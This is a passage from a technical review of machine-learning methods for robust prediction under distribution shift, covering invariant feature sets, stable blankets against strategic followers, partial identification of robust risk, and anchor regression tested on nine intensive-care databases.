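Liu and colleagues tested the method on Alzheimer's disease, using brain volumes, genetic information and demographics to predict a score for how well patients manage daily activities. Seven age groups served as environments, and each of three random splits used four for training and three for testing. The graph they learned from the data violated their condition. Searching 25,307 classes took 42 hours, while searching the full set of about 34 million subsets would have taken an estimated 6.4 years.

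The largest squared error in any test group was 0.89 with this method. Choosing the subset by its loss on validation data, as Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria do, gave 1.07, anchor regression gave 1.14, and an ordinary model gave 1.40. The sample had only 757 patients, with 27 in the youngest group. In simulations that violated the condition, the advantage over choosing by validation loss was much smaller, 1.08 against 1.10.

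### People who respond to the predictor

So far, the target distribution has not depended on the predictor. But people often change their behavior once they know how an institution makes predictions about them. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts the probability of a claim from a car's color and number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only safety features affect the probability of a claim. A customer who wants a lower premium can install safety features, which lowers both the prediction and the true risk, or choose a different color, which lowers only the prediction.

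They also describe a case from American credit scoring. For a fee, companies added applicants to a stranger's old, well-maintained credit card account. This improved the applicants' records without changing how they repaid their debts. According to an estimate they cite, being added to one such account moved 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit class. The score developer FICO announced in 2007 that it would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might violate a rule on accounts shared by spouses, it instead reduced the accounts' weight in the score.

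Kühne and colleagues model such situations as a prediction-intervention game. A leader chooses a predictor f. A follower sees it and chooses an environment e, by intervening on certain features, so as to maximize a utility V_e(f). The leader wants to

minimize over f: sup of R_e(f) over the environments e that maximize V_e(f).

The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants. The risk in the game can't exceed the worst-case risk over all environments the follower could create, so a predictor with a small worst-case risk also has a small risk in the game, whatever the follower wants. But it may be more cautious than necessary. In one example, a predictor that uses a manipulable feature has an error of 0.67 in the game and 1.33 in the worst case, while a predictor that ignores the features has an error of 1 in both cases.

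### The stable blanket

A leader can safely use the causal parents of the label, and also some of its effects if the follower can't tamper with them. A linear model from Kühne and colleagues' simulations illustrates this. All noise terms are independent with variance 1.

X₂ ← N₂
X₁ ← 1.1X₂ + 0.3N₁
Y ← X₁ + 0.8X₂ + 0.4N
X₃ ← 1.2Y + 0.5N₃
X₄ ← 1.4Y + 0.55X₂ + 0.2N₄
X₅ ← 1.3X₄ + 0.2N₅

The follower can intervene on X₁ and X₄. The label directly affects X₃ and X₄, which makes them its children in the graph. X₄ is forbidden because the follower can change it, and X₅ is forbidden because it is downstream of X₄. The stable blanket consists of

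- the causal parents of the label, here X₁ and X₂,
- its children that aren't forbidden, here X₃, and
- any other direct causes of those children, of which there are none here.

X₁ stays in the set even though the follower can change it, because changing X₁ also changes the label through an equation the follower can't alter. The table gives the squared error of the best linear predictor from the training distribution.

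| Features used | Training | X₄ raised by 0.25 | X₄ raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal parents (X₁, X₂) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket (X₁, X₂, X₃) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that avoid forbidden features. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted features add no information about the label, and the relation between the stable blanket and the label is the same in every environment. The stable-blanket predictor therefore never has a higher risk than the predictor that uses the causal parents in the same environment.

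In the game, however, the follower may choose different environments for different predictors. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket is never worse than the causal parents for two kinds of follower. The first wants to maximize the leader's risk. Since the stable blanket has the lower risk in every environment, its maximum risk is lower too. The second, like most applicants for credit or insurance, wants a high (or low) average prediction and has a cost that depends on the features but not on the predictor. In each environment, both predictors' average prediction equals the average label. The follower therefore chooses the same environment for both, and the stable blanket does at least as well there.

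The order can reverse for other followers. Suppose that half the labels are 1 in environment A and a third are 1 in environment B, where an extra feature reveals the label. That feature is in the stable blanket but is not a causal parent. The follower chooses the environment with the smaller average squared prediction. If the leader uses the parents, the predictions are 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B, so the follower chooses B and the leader's Brier score is 0.22. If the leader uses the stable blanket, the predictions in B are 0 or 1 and their average square is 1/3, compared with 1/4 in A, so the follower chooses A and the leader's score is 0.25.

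### When no other predictor does better

A predictor that uses forbidden features might still have a smaller worst-case risk than the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues rule this out if the follower can intervene strongly enough. For every environment e, there must be a partner environment e′ in which the stable blanket has the same distribution as in e, but the forbidden features add no information about the label to that in the other features. For any predictor g, with f as the stable-blanket predictor,

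R(g; e′) ≥ R(f; e′) = R(f; e).

The inequality holds because f is the best predictor in e′, and the equality holds because the label and the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e and e′. Every environment e has such an e′, so no g has a smaller worst-case risk than f. The same conclusion holds if the follower can only come arbitrarily close to such an e′.

Partners exist if the follower can replace all the children they control with pure noise and the graph satisfies the condition Liu and colleagues use. The linear model satisfies this condition, so if the follower can turn X₄ into noise, no predictor has a worst-case error below 0.08. The result doesn't hold for weak followers. If the follower can move X₄ by at most 0.25, the predictor with all five features has an error below 0.07, even when the follower chooses the worst shift for each case separately.

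Kühne and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the graph condition fails. It has the same graph as the test-kit example but different numbers. Suppose that half the patients are ill, that one kit is always right, and that the other is right in 90% of cases. The test result is downstream of the choice of kit, so it is forbidden. The stable blanket is empty, and predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25. But a predictor that uses both the result and the kit never scores above 0.09, however hospitals assign the kits.

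For this graph, whether using or ignoring the test is best depends on the numbers. For regression with squared loss, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the condition has a model in which the stable blanket isn't worst-case optimal. Every graph also has a model in which it is, such as one where the causal parents determine the label exactly. So when the condition fails, a developer can't tell from the graph whether the stable blanket is optimal and has to estimate worst-case risks, as Liu and colleagues do.

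### Simulations and the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game with a neural network as the follower. In the linear model, the errors of the predictors using the parents and the stable blanket stayed constant as the follower's interventions grew stronger, while the error of the predictor using all features rose sharply. In a nonlinear model, the errors of the parent and stable-blanket predictors also rose slightly. A follower can push cases into regions where the leader has estimated the regression poorly, or where X₃ is less informative. The reduced information from X₃ accounted for about 80% of the increase in the stable blanket's error.

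They also ran the game on the light tunnel, the laboratory device used earlier to test causal discovery. The label came from the first infrared sensor, and the features were the color settings of the light source and the readings of two other pairs of sensors. The follower wanted a low average prediction and could choose among up to 49 environments that changed the last pair.

The published graph of the device implies that the stable blanket contains only the color settings. But independence tests contradicted that graph, and Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden influence on all the sensors, such as background light. If that influence exists, the stable blanket also includes the middle pair of sensors. Their method, stabilized classification, doesn't need a graph. It tests which sets of features are invariant across the training environments and averages the classifiers built on the most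 predictive invariant sets. From three training environments, it selected exactly the color settings and the middle pair.

This predictor had the lowest error in the comparison, except when the follower had only a few environments to choose from. The follower could noticeably lower the average prediction only against the predictor that used all features. That predictor also had the highest error once most environments were available. The result supports learning invariant sets from data when the graph is doubtful. However, it comes from one device, and Kühne and colleagues proposed the hidden influence only after the tests had contradicted the published graph.

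With hidden variables, there may also no longer be a single best invariant set. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, which of two invariant sets has the lower error depends on how strongly the label affects a certain feature, even though the graph stays the same. The two sets have errors of 0.20 and 0.75 when the effect is strong, and 0.80 and 0.75 when it is weak.

### Conditions and guarantees

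The results on the stable blanket in the table assume that the graph is known, that there are no hidden variables, and that the follower can't alter the label's mechanism.

| Condition | Predictor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The family contains every distribution with the same P(Y \| X_S) | Mean label given the invariant set S | Smallest worst-case risk, on a family that depends on S |
| Noise is additive, and some intervention makes the features independent of the hidden confounder | Causal function f | Smallest worst-case squared error, if the data determine f wherever the target features lie |
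| Interventions are bounded and the confounder still influences the features | Causal function f | Constant squared error if the noise is additive, but another predictor may have a smaller worst-case error |
| Mutable mechanisms change arbitrarily, and the graph condition holds | Intervention predictor with all stable features | Smallest worst-case squared error among the intervention predictors |
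| The follower intervenes in any way on the permitted targets | Stable blanket | Lowest risk in every environment among predictors without forbidden features |
| The follower maximizes the leader's risk, or the average prediction minus a cost | Stable blanket | Never worse in the game than the causal parents |
| The follower can replace the children they control with noise, and the graph condition holds | Stable blanket | Smallest worst-case risk among all predictors |
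| The graph condition fails | Any of the above that relies on it | No general guarantee of the smallest worst-case risk from the graph alone |

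## What can be guaranteed when the training data do not show every shift

Most of these guarantees assume that the developer can work out a predictor's worst-case risk. Data from a few hospitals or years often don't determine that risk, because the target may shift in a way that none of those hospitals or years did. More records from the same hospitals wouldn't help, because several causal models can fit the training distributions exactly and still imply different target distributions.

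### A shift in an unseen direction

Suppose that

X₁ = A₁ + η₁, X₂ = A₂ + η₂, Y = X₁ + cX₂ + (1 − c)η₂ + N,

where A₁ and A₂ are shifts, c is the causal effect of X₂, and η₁, η₂ and N are independent noise terms with variance 1. Unless c = 1, η₂ also affects the label directly and so acts as a hidden confounder.

The training environments differ in A₁, but A₂ is zero in all of them. X₂ then equals η₂, and the label is X₁ + X₂ + N whatever the value of c. If A₂ has mean square s in the target, the predictor X₁ + bX₂ has the risk

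1 + (1 − b)² + s(c − b)².

In training, s = 0, so b = 1 is best and c does not affect the risk. At s = 4, a predictor with b = 1 has a risk of 1 if c = 1, 5 if c = 0, and 17 if c = −1.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if every model that fits the training distributions gives it the same value, and partially identified if those models only restrict it to a range. Here the risk is identified under shifts in A₁ but not under shifts in A₂, where it becomes partially identified once an expert limits c, say to between −1 and 1.

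Anchor regression doesn't reveal the problem. With the environment as the anchor, it returns b = 1 at every γ, so the solutions at γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree. That agreement is good evidence of stability under shifts in A₁ but provides no evidence about stability under shifts in A₂.

### The lowest risk that anyone can guarantee

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, take a second maximum, over the models that fit. Let Θ be the set of these models and 𝒫_θ the target family under model θ. The worst-case robust risk of f is

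sup of W(f; 𝒫_θ) over all θ in Θ.

Its minimum over all predictors is the best guarantee that any method can extract from the training distributions.

The analysis assumes a linear model with squared loss, X = A + η and Y = βᵀX + ξ. The shift A acts on the features and is independent of the noise terms η and ξ, which may be correlated but whose joint distribution never changes. One training environment has no shift. The training data then determine β only in the directions in which A varied, and β_S denotes this part of β. The rest of β could be anything, so an expert has to supply a limit C on the length of β. The unknown part then has a length of at most K = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²).

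In seen directions, γM limits the mean square of the target's shifts, where M describes the training shifts. In unseen directions the limit is γ′. The worst-case robust risk of coefficients b is

R₀(b) + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + γ′(K + ‖b_U‖)²,

where R₀ is the risk in the unshifted environment and b_U is the part of b that lies in the unseen directions. The first two terms are the kind of objective that anchor regression and DRIG minimize. The third is the price of not knowing the rest of β.

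In the example, limiting c to values between −1 and 1 gives C = √2 and K = 1. The table leaves out shifts in A₁, which don't affect any of these predictors.

| Predictor | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares and anchor regression (b = 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 17.00 |
| X₁ alone (b = 0) | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Best b for each s | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

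The best b falls from 1 to 0.6 at s = 0.25 and reaches 0 at s = 1. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, once γ′ passes a threshold, the best predictor ignores the unseen directions, and the lowest worst-case robust risk is γ′K² plus a term that doesn't depend on γ′. Even the best guarantee therefore gets worse linearly with γ′. For least squares and anchor regression, the slope is (K + ‖b_U‖)². In the example, this is 4, compared with 1 for the best predictor.

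How much this matters depends on C, which can't be estimated from the training data. If K were 10 in the example, the two slopes would be 121 and 100. Ignoring X₂ would then help relatively little, and neither guarantee would be very useful.

Ignoring X₂ is also a compromise between models that call for different predictors. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in a revised version of the paper, give the best coefficients for a known model as

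β + (M_test + Σ_η)⁻¹ Σ_ηξ,

where M_test is the limit on the target's shifts, Σ_η is the covariance of η, and Σ_ηξ is its covariance with ξ. At s = 4 the formula gives b = 1 if c = 1, b = 0.2 if c = 0, and b = −0.6 if c = −1.

In simulations by Kostin and colleagues with shifts only in directions seen in training, the risk of anchor regression leveled off as the shifts grew, while the risk of least squares kept rising. When they added shifts in unseen directions, the risk of every method rose linearly, but much more steeply for least squares and anchor regression than for their own estimator, whose risk stayed close to the theoretical lower bound.

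They also predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which researchers had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. The test data contained different shares of cells with one of the other two suppressed. When the test data had no such cells, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once a third of the test cells came from an unseen intervention, both did worse than least squares, and the new estimator did better than all of them. Its lead grew with the share of cells from unseen interventions.

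This is a realistic warning about methods that guard only against the shifts seen in training, but it is weaker evidence about worst cases because each published error is an average over 28 genes and three training sets. The interventions also acted on the features, as the theory requires. The model doesn't cover shifts that act directly on the label or a hidden confounder.

### Bounds from a causal graph

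A developer with a causal graph can do without linearity and without a limit on effect sizes. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use selection nodes to mark the mechanisms in which each source may differ from the target. They bound a classifier's target risk by

the maximum of R(f; P) over all target distributions P from causal models that have this graph, reproduce every source distribution and keep the unmarked mechanisms the same.

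Calculating such bounds is called partial transportability. The bound is tight, so nobody could prove a lower one from the same graph and sources.

When the variables are discrete, the worst-case risk is a maximum over finitely many unknowns. With one binary feature X and a binary label, each case belongs to one of four types, however complicated the hidden influences are: the label would be 0 regardless of X, 1 regardless of X, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Dividing each type by the actual value of X gives eight groups, and the unknowns are the shares of these groups in each source and in the target. The source distributions and the shared mechanisms impose linear equations on these shares. The risk is also linear in the shares, so a standard linear program finds the worst target.

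For images, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network and use the same network wherever two distributions share a mechanism. They search by gradient steps for networks that fit the sources and make the classifier's target risk as large as possible. To train a robust classifier, they repeat three steps:

1. Search for the worst target for the current classifier.
2. Draw data from it and add them to a collection.
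3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its largest risk over the datasets in the collection.

Jalaldoust and colleagues stop searching for new targets when the latest one hardly raises the largest risk. On Colored MNIST, the first target tied color to the label. The next classifier used color, so the second search found a target with the link reversed, and the classifier after that used the digit. Its estimated worst-case error was 0.25, the same as for a classifier trained without color, compared with 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM. They say the comparison is unequal because their method receives the graph and the others can't use it.

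A gradient search can also miss the worst target, in which case its result is not an upper bound on the error. This seems to have happened in one of the paper's own examples, which has a binary feature, a binary label and a hidden confounder. The target shares the label's mechanism with the first source and the feature's mechanism with the second. Predicting that the label is the opposite of the feature is wrong in at most 11% of cases in either source, and the reported worst-case error is 18%.

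The stated constraints allow a far worse target. In 72% of the first source's cases, the feature is 1 and the label is 0. The data are compatible with the label staying 0 in all these cases even if the feature changed. In the second source, the feature is 0 in 86% of cases, and the confounder could make it 0 in all of those 72%. A target that combines the two mechanisms then has feature 0 and label 0 in 72% of cases, all of which the rule gets wrong. For a problem this small, the linear program would have found such a target.

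The method also needs a graph, which Jalaldoust and colleagues admit is hard to draw for text and images. A sample from the target can replace some of the knowledge in the graph. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the bounds help when there is little or no target data and are no longer needed once there is enough.

### Synthetic environments from a single distribution

A developer may have only one training distribution and no graph. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, show that such data can still contain a clue to the causal predictor. Their structural assumption is

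Y = g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal function and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X). X may also contain effects of the label, as long as g₀ doesn't use them. It follows that the causal function's average squared error is the same at every value it predicts.

A predictor that uses an effect of the label often lacks this property. Suppose X₁, ε and δ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + δ. (The theory requires predictions with a continuous distribution, but two-valued variables are easier to follow.) The least-squares predictor of Y is ½X₁ + ½X₂.

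| Predictor | Squared error when it predicts −2, 0 or 2 | Squared error when it predicts −1 or 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Causal function, X₁ | – | 1 | 1.00 |

Least squares has half the risk of the causal function, but its risk would rise toward 1 if cases with predictions of −1 or 1 became more common. Yang and colleagues produce such changes by reweighting the training cases according to the prediction, and call the results synthetic environments. A predictor has the same risk in all of them exactly when its average squared error is the same at every predicted value. Instead of trying every weighting, they can check only the environments that keep the cases with predictions up to t, for every threshold t.

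Write r for the prediction error Y − g(X). The penalty T(g) is the average of

( E[r² · 1{g(X) ≤ t}] − E[r²] · P(g(X) ≤ t) )²

over thresholds t drawn from the distribution of the predictions, where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method minimizes E[r²] + λT(g).

For any λ, this objective equals a worst-case risk over reweightings by prediction, minus a penalty for large changes in the weights. The penalty shrinks as λ grows. The identity allows negative weights, so for large λ the objective may be only an upper bound when the reweightings are restricted to genuine distributions. The reweightings also leave P(Y | X) unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change in how X₂ depends on the label. If X₂ became −Y + δ in the example, the risk of least squares would rise to 3.50. Only the causal function is safe from such a change, so the method has to recover it.

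Recovery requires an orthogonality condition: E[g(X)ε] = 0 for every predictor g with T(g) = 0. The causal function is itself such a predictor, so for each of the others

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(g₀(X) − g(X))²] + E[ε²] ≥ E[ε²].

The causal function therefore has the lowest risk among predictors with zero penalty, and the solution approaches it as λ grows.

The condition fails for normal distributions. If X₁, ε and δ are normal with variance 1, least squares still gives ½X₁ + ½X₂, but the error is now independent of the prediction. This predictor has zero penalty and a lower risk than X₁, so the method selects it at every λ. A hidden confounder can also break the condition, and data from a single distribution can't show whether the condition holds.

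A developer can test whether a given predictor has zero penalty. The test statistic is n times the estimated penalty, divided by the variance of the squared errors, and must be computed on data not used to choose the predictor. For the causal function, it follows a known distribution in large samples and exceeds 0.461 with probability 5%. For other predictors with zero penalty, the critical value must be found by resampling. A high statistic is evidence against invariance, but a low one doesn't show that a predictor is causal, since least squares would pass in the normal example.

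Yang and colleagues tested their method in a linear simulation with deliberately non-normal noise. When they changed how an effect of the label arose, ERM's squared error rose from 2.86 to between 8.93 and 13.86. With a very large λ, their method's error stayed at about 4.0 throughout, as did the causal function's. The method did less well with a neural network on a nonlinear problem. The best λ reduced the largest error across three shifts from 5.01 to 2.30, but the causal function's error was about 1, and the error without a shift rose from 0.50 to 1.46.

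With several environments, the method computes the penalty within each one. Yang and colleagues tested the method with and without DRIG on the retinal-cell data that Berarducci and colleagues used, again predicting one gene from nine others. The table gives the largest mean squared error over 50 test interventions on other genes, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

| Interventions in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Penalty | Penalty and DRIG |
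|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | – | – | 0.74 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The penalty helps most when there are few interventions to learn from, which is the case it was built for. But Yang and colleagues chose the settings by the test error, so these figures show what each method could achieve with ideal tuning. With no interventions to learn from, the best λ was the largest they tried in every draw, and they have no rule for choosing λ from data. They also picked the 50 test interventions because least squares did worst on them, which favors any method that departs from least squares.

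### The cost of searching for invariant sets

Even when the training environments determine the invariant predictor, finding it may take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to decide, given the exact covariances of features and label in two environments, whether there is a nonempty set of features whose regression coefficients are the same in both and not all zero.

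Checking whether one set of features is invariant takes two regressions, but finding an invariant set is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists suspect, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the number of features. The proof translates each logical formula into a pair of covariance matrices, so that finding an invariant set amounts to finding values that make the formula true. The problem stays hard even when the environments differ enough to determine the causal coefficients uniquely.

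Invariant prediction remains hard even when approximate coefficients are enough. When the task is only to find a few relevant features among many, the lasso is fast and predicts reasonably well under mild conditions, even if it selects some wrong features. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method has a comparable guarantee for invariant prediction in general, because a fast method's error may shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, and typical hospital data may not be among them. The mixed-integer method described earlier can also certify how close its solution is to the optimum on a given dataset.

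Gu and colleagues offer a relaxation that gives up the exact search:

minimize over b: pooled squared error + γ Σ w_k(j) |b_j|.

The weight w_k(j) is an upper limit on how much predictions vary between environments when the regression includes feature j. The parameter k sets how much computation goes into the weights. In the two-feature example, the penalty falls on the shortcut because every regression that includes it changes between environments.

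If the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a small k is enough to recover the causal coefficients at large γ. Without that structure, k may have to be as large as the number of features, which makes the method as slow as an exhaustive search. At moderate γ, the solution lies between pooled least squares and the causal coefficients. It minimizes a worst-case objective over a set that allows more uncertainty in the directions of the shortcuts.

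The penalty of Yang and colleagues avoids subsets because it depends on the features only through the prediction. It is fast to compute for one predictor, but their guarantees concern the exact minimizer. With two coefficients, they found that minimizer by trying every point on a grid. For neural networks, they use gradient descent on a smoothed penalty, and the result is not guaranteed to be the exact minimizer.

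## Choosing how much robustness to ask for, and when to use target data

A developer who has chosen a robust method still has to set its strength, through a parameter such as the radius ρ in DRO or γ in anchor regression. Developers usually tune a parameter by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Here the developer has no cases from the target, and held-out cases from the training environments contain no new shift, so tuning on them favors the least robust predictor.

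The worked example for anchor regression shows how much a wrong choice of γ increases prediction error in the target. In that example, X = A + H and Y = X + H, and the mean square of the anchor A is 1 in training and s in the target. The best γ equals s.

| Robustness strength | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 | Risk at s = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| γ = 4 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
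| γ = 16 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Choosing γ too large at most doubles the risk when nothing shifts, while choosing it too small adds risk that grows without limit as s increases. Erring on the high side is therefore safer, but only if the target shifts in A and nothing else.

### Three ways to set the strength

Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest choosing γ from prior knowledge of the size of the shift. Since γ scales the mean square of the shift, an expert who expects shifts twice as large as those in training would set γ = 4. Few experts can give such a number for a hospital they have never seen, and even when they can, ordinary regularization can change the best γ.

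Another way to choose γ is to leave out one environment at a time, as in DomainBed, and pick the value with the lowest average error. This requires no expert, but it only measures shifts between the training environments. Suppose six hospitals have anchor values of 1 or −1, three of each, and the predictor has no intercept. Whichever hospital the developer leaves out, s is 1, so the procedure picks γ = 1. If the target hospital has an anchor value of 4, s is 16, and the risk is 4.25 when it could have been 0.94.

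Since the aim is a small worst-case risk, the developer could instead pick the γ with the lowest error on the worst held-out environment. This works poorly when some hospitals are inherently harder to predict than others. Suppose one hospital has A = 0 but extra label noise with variance 3, and another has A = 2 and no extra noise.

| Quantity | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the noisy hospital | 3.25 | 3.64 |
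| Risk in the shifted hospital | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Noisy hospital, excess over a local model | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Shifted hospital, excess over a local model | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The noisy hospital has the larger risk at both values of γ, so this procedure picks γ = 1, which suits a hospital that hasn't shifted. Subtracting the error of a model trained in the same hospital fixes the problem here, because the shifted hospital then has the largest excess error and the procedure picks γ = 4.

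Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, recommend reporting the performance of a local model, trained on the target's own data, for a similar reason. Their sepsis model from one American database seemed to transfer perfectly to a database from Boston, with an AUROC of 0.749 on the first and 0.769 on the second, but a model trained on the Boston data reached 0.824. Even this comparison doesn't show how a model would perform on a target more extreme than every training hospital.

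The two-step cross-validation of Makar and colleagues avoids choosing a shift size by requiring invariance, but it needs shortcut labels.

### Nine intensive-care databases

The most detailed test of these choices comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of about 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China. The tasks were to predict

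- creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in 24 hours,
- lactate, a sign of poor circulation, in 4 hours,
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and
- circulatory failure within 8 hours.

Londschien and colleagues used six databases as the core. One each came from Amsterdam, Salzburg, a Swiss hospital, and a group of 207 American hospitals, and two came from a Boston hospital that changed its clinical information system in 2008. They kept the other three databases separate as the most dissimilar. One is from a Chinese children's hospital. Another, from Zigong in China, includes only patients with a suspected infection. The third covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser measurements.

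They trained on five of the six core databases to test on the sixth, and on all six to test on each of the three dissimilar databases. They used database identity as the anchor.

### Anchor boosting

Linear models may miss interactions between a patient's measurements, so Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting. In ordinary boosting, each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Anchor boosting does the same, but replaces the squared error with the anchor objective and its penalty on the databases' mean residuals. For numerical labels, it works as follows:

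1. Start by predicting the mean label for everyone.
2. For each patient, compute the residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean residual in that patient's database. At γ = 4, a patient with a residual of 0.5 in a database with a mean residual of 0.2 gets 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1.
3. Fit a small tree to these numbers. The tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves.
4. Choose the values of all leaves together so as to minimize the anchor objective.
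5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the prediction and return to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

The leaf values have to be solved for jointly because changing one changes the mean residuals of the databases, and therefore the best values for the other leaves. An earlier proposal by Bühlmann didn't solve for them jointly. When Londschien and colleagues tried boosting that way, training diverged at γ of 50 or more, even with very small steps. For yes-or-no labels, they use the score residuals of Kook and colleagues with a probit model, because the penalized logistic loss isn't convex.

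The worst-case theorem for anchor regression doesn't cover the trees. Outside the range of the training data, a tree's prediction stays constant, whereas a linear model continues its trend. Staying constant prevents absurd predictions for unusual patients, but it also rules out the extrapolation that the linear guarantee depends on.

### What the gains are worth

With a suitable γ above 1, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by around 1% on four targets (the 207 American hospitals, the Swiss hospital, the older Boston data and Chicago) and by around 3% on the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression improved results by 1% to 3% on Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare events, improved by around 4% on the children's hospital and 1% on some other targets. These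 figures come from curves of target performance against γ, so they show what a good choice of γ could achieve, and a developer who must choose γ without target data may gain less.

Error falls slowly as a hospital collects more patients, so a 1% gain can be equivalent to having many more of them. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many local patients a model trained only on target data would need to match the external model. They drew random subsets of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, trained a model on each, and repeated this 20 times. For creatinine, the best γ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the external model, with boosting on the older Boston data and with the linear model on Salzburg, Zigong and the 207 American hospitals.

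The same measure shows how dissimilar a target is. A local model needs fewer than 100 patients to match the external models at the children's hospital, so that hospital is by far the most dissimilar target. Ranking hospitals by raw error would be misleading, because errors differ between databases by much more than anchor regression can reduce them. Anchor regression's theory assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, so the hospital with the largest shift also has the largest error. In these data, a hospital can have a large error just because its patients are hard to predict.

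Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are greatest for the most dissimilar targets, but their results only partly support this. The children's hospital had the largest reduction in squared error but a relatively small gain in equivalent patients. The 207 American hospitals, which aren't among the dissimilar targets, had one of the largest gains in equivalent patients.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the mechanism in the theory. Anchor regression requires an anchor that the patient's condition doesn't affect. Among the anchors Londschien and colleagues tried were diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay, and patient identity. For lactate, linear anchor regression could still improve predictions for Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital with every anchor they tried. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations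 of its assumptions. But if such different anchors all help, the penalty may partly work as general regularization, without identifying the directions in which hospitals differ.

### Why the selected γ was too small

When Londschien and colleagues left out one core database at a time, the procedure typically picked a γ between 1 and 4. They consider this reasonable for another hospital like the core ones but too small for the three dissimilar databases. As in the six-hospital example, this happens because no core database is as far from the others as a children's hospital is from all of them. Switching to the worst core database wouldn't solve this because of the unequal noise.

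Prior knowledge of the shift wouldn't have been enough to choose γ either, because the best γ also depended on the strength λ of the linear models' elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero. When Londschien and colleagues made λ ten times larger, the best γ became about ten times smaller.

They know of no explanation for this pattern, but the small examples show how such an interaction can arise. In the worked example with s = 4 in the target, the best γ is 4 without a ridge penalty. Adding a ridge penalty λb² with λ = 0.25 lowers the best γ to 2.5, because the ridge penalty already moves the slope down toward the causal one. In the other example, where the anchor moves the hidden confounder, the robust slope is higher than the least-squares slope. The ridge penalty therefore moves the slope away from the robust one, and the best γ rises from 4 to 6.75. So a developer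 shouldn't rely on the product of λ and γ staying constant, and should tune the two together.

For anchor boosting, changing the number or depth of trees had no clear effect on the best γ, although its results were noisier.

### When to use target patients

Many hospitals can collect some labeled cases before they start using a model. Londschien and colleagues compared three ways to build the model with different numbers of target patients.

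With very few patients, the external model works best as it is. Target data don't help at this stage, even for choosing γ.

With more patients, refitting the external model is better. For a linear model with external coefficients b_ext, this means

minimize over b: Σ (yᵢ − bᵀxᵢ)² over the target patients + α‖b − b_ext‖².

The penalty keeps the new coefficients close to the external ones unless data from the target patients provide enough evidence against them. For boosted trees, refitting keeps the splits and replaces each leaf's value with a weighted average of its old value and the best value for the target patients. A leaf that no target patient reaches keeps its old value. Cross-validation on the target patients selects both the weights and γ, so the developer no longer has to guess the size of the shift.

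With a large number of patients, a model trained only on the target is best, and the external data add nothing.

The number of local patients at which one approach overtakes another varies widely. For the five core databases other than Salzburg, a local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unadjusted external model, and external data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Between these points, the local model beat the unadjusted external model but lost to the refitted one. For creatinine and lactate in the children's hospital, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external one.

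Londschien and colleagues extended the curves beyond the available data, so the higher numbers are rough. The Amsterdam database, for example, has only 8,946 patients for the creatinine task. The team also drew target patients at random from years of records, whereas a new hospital's first 100 patients might all come from one winter and would then be less informative about later patients.

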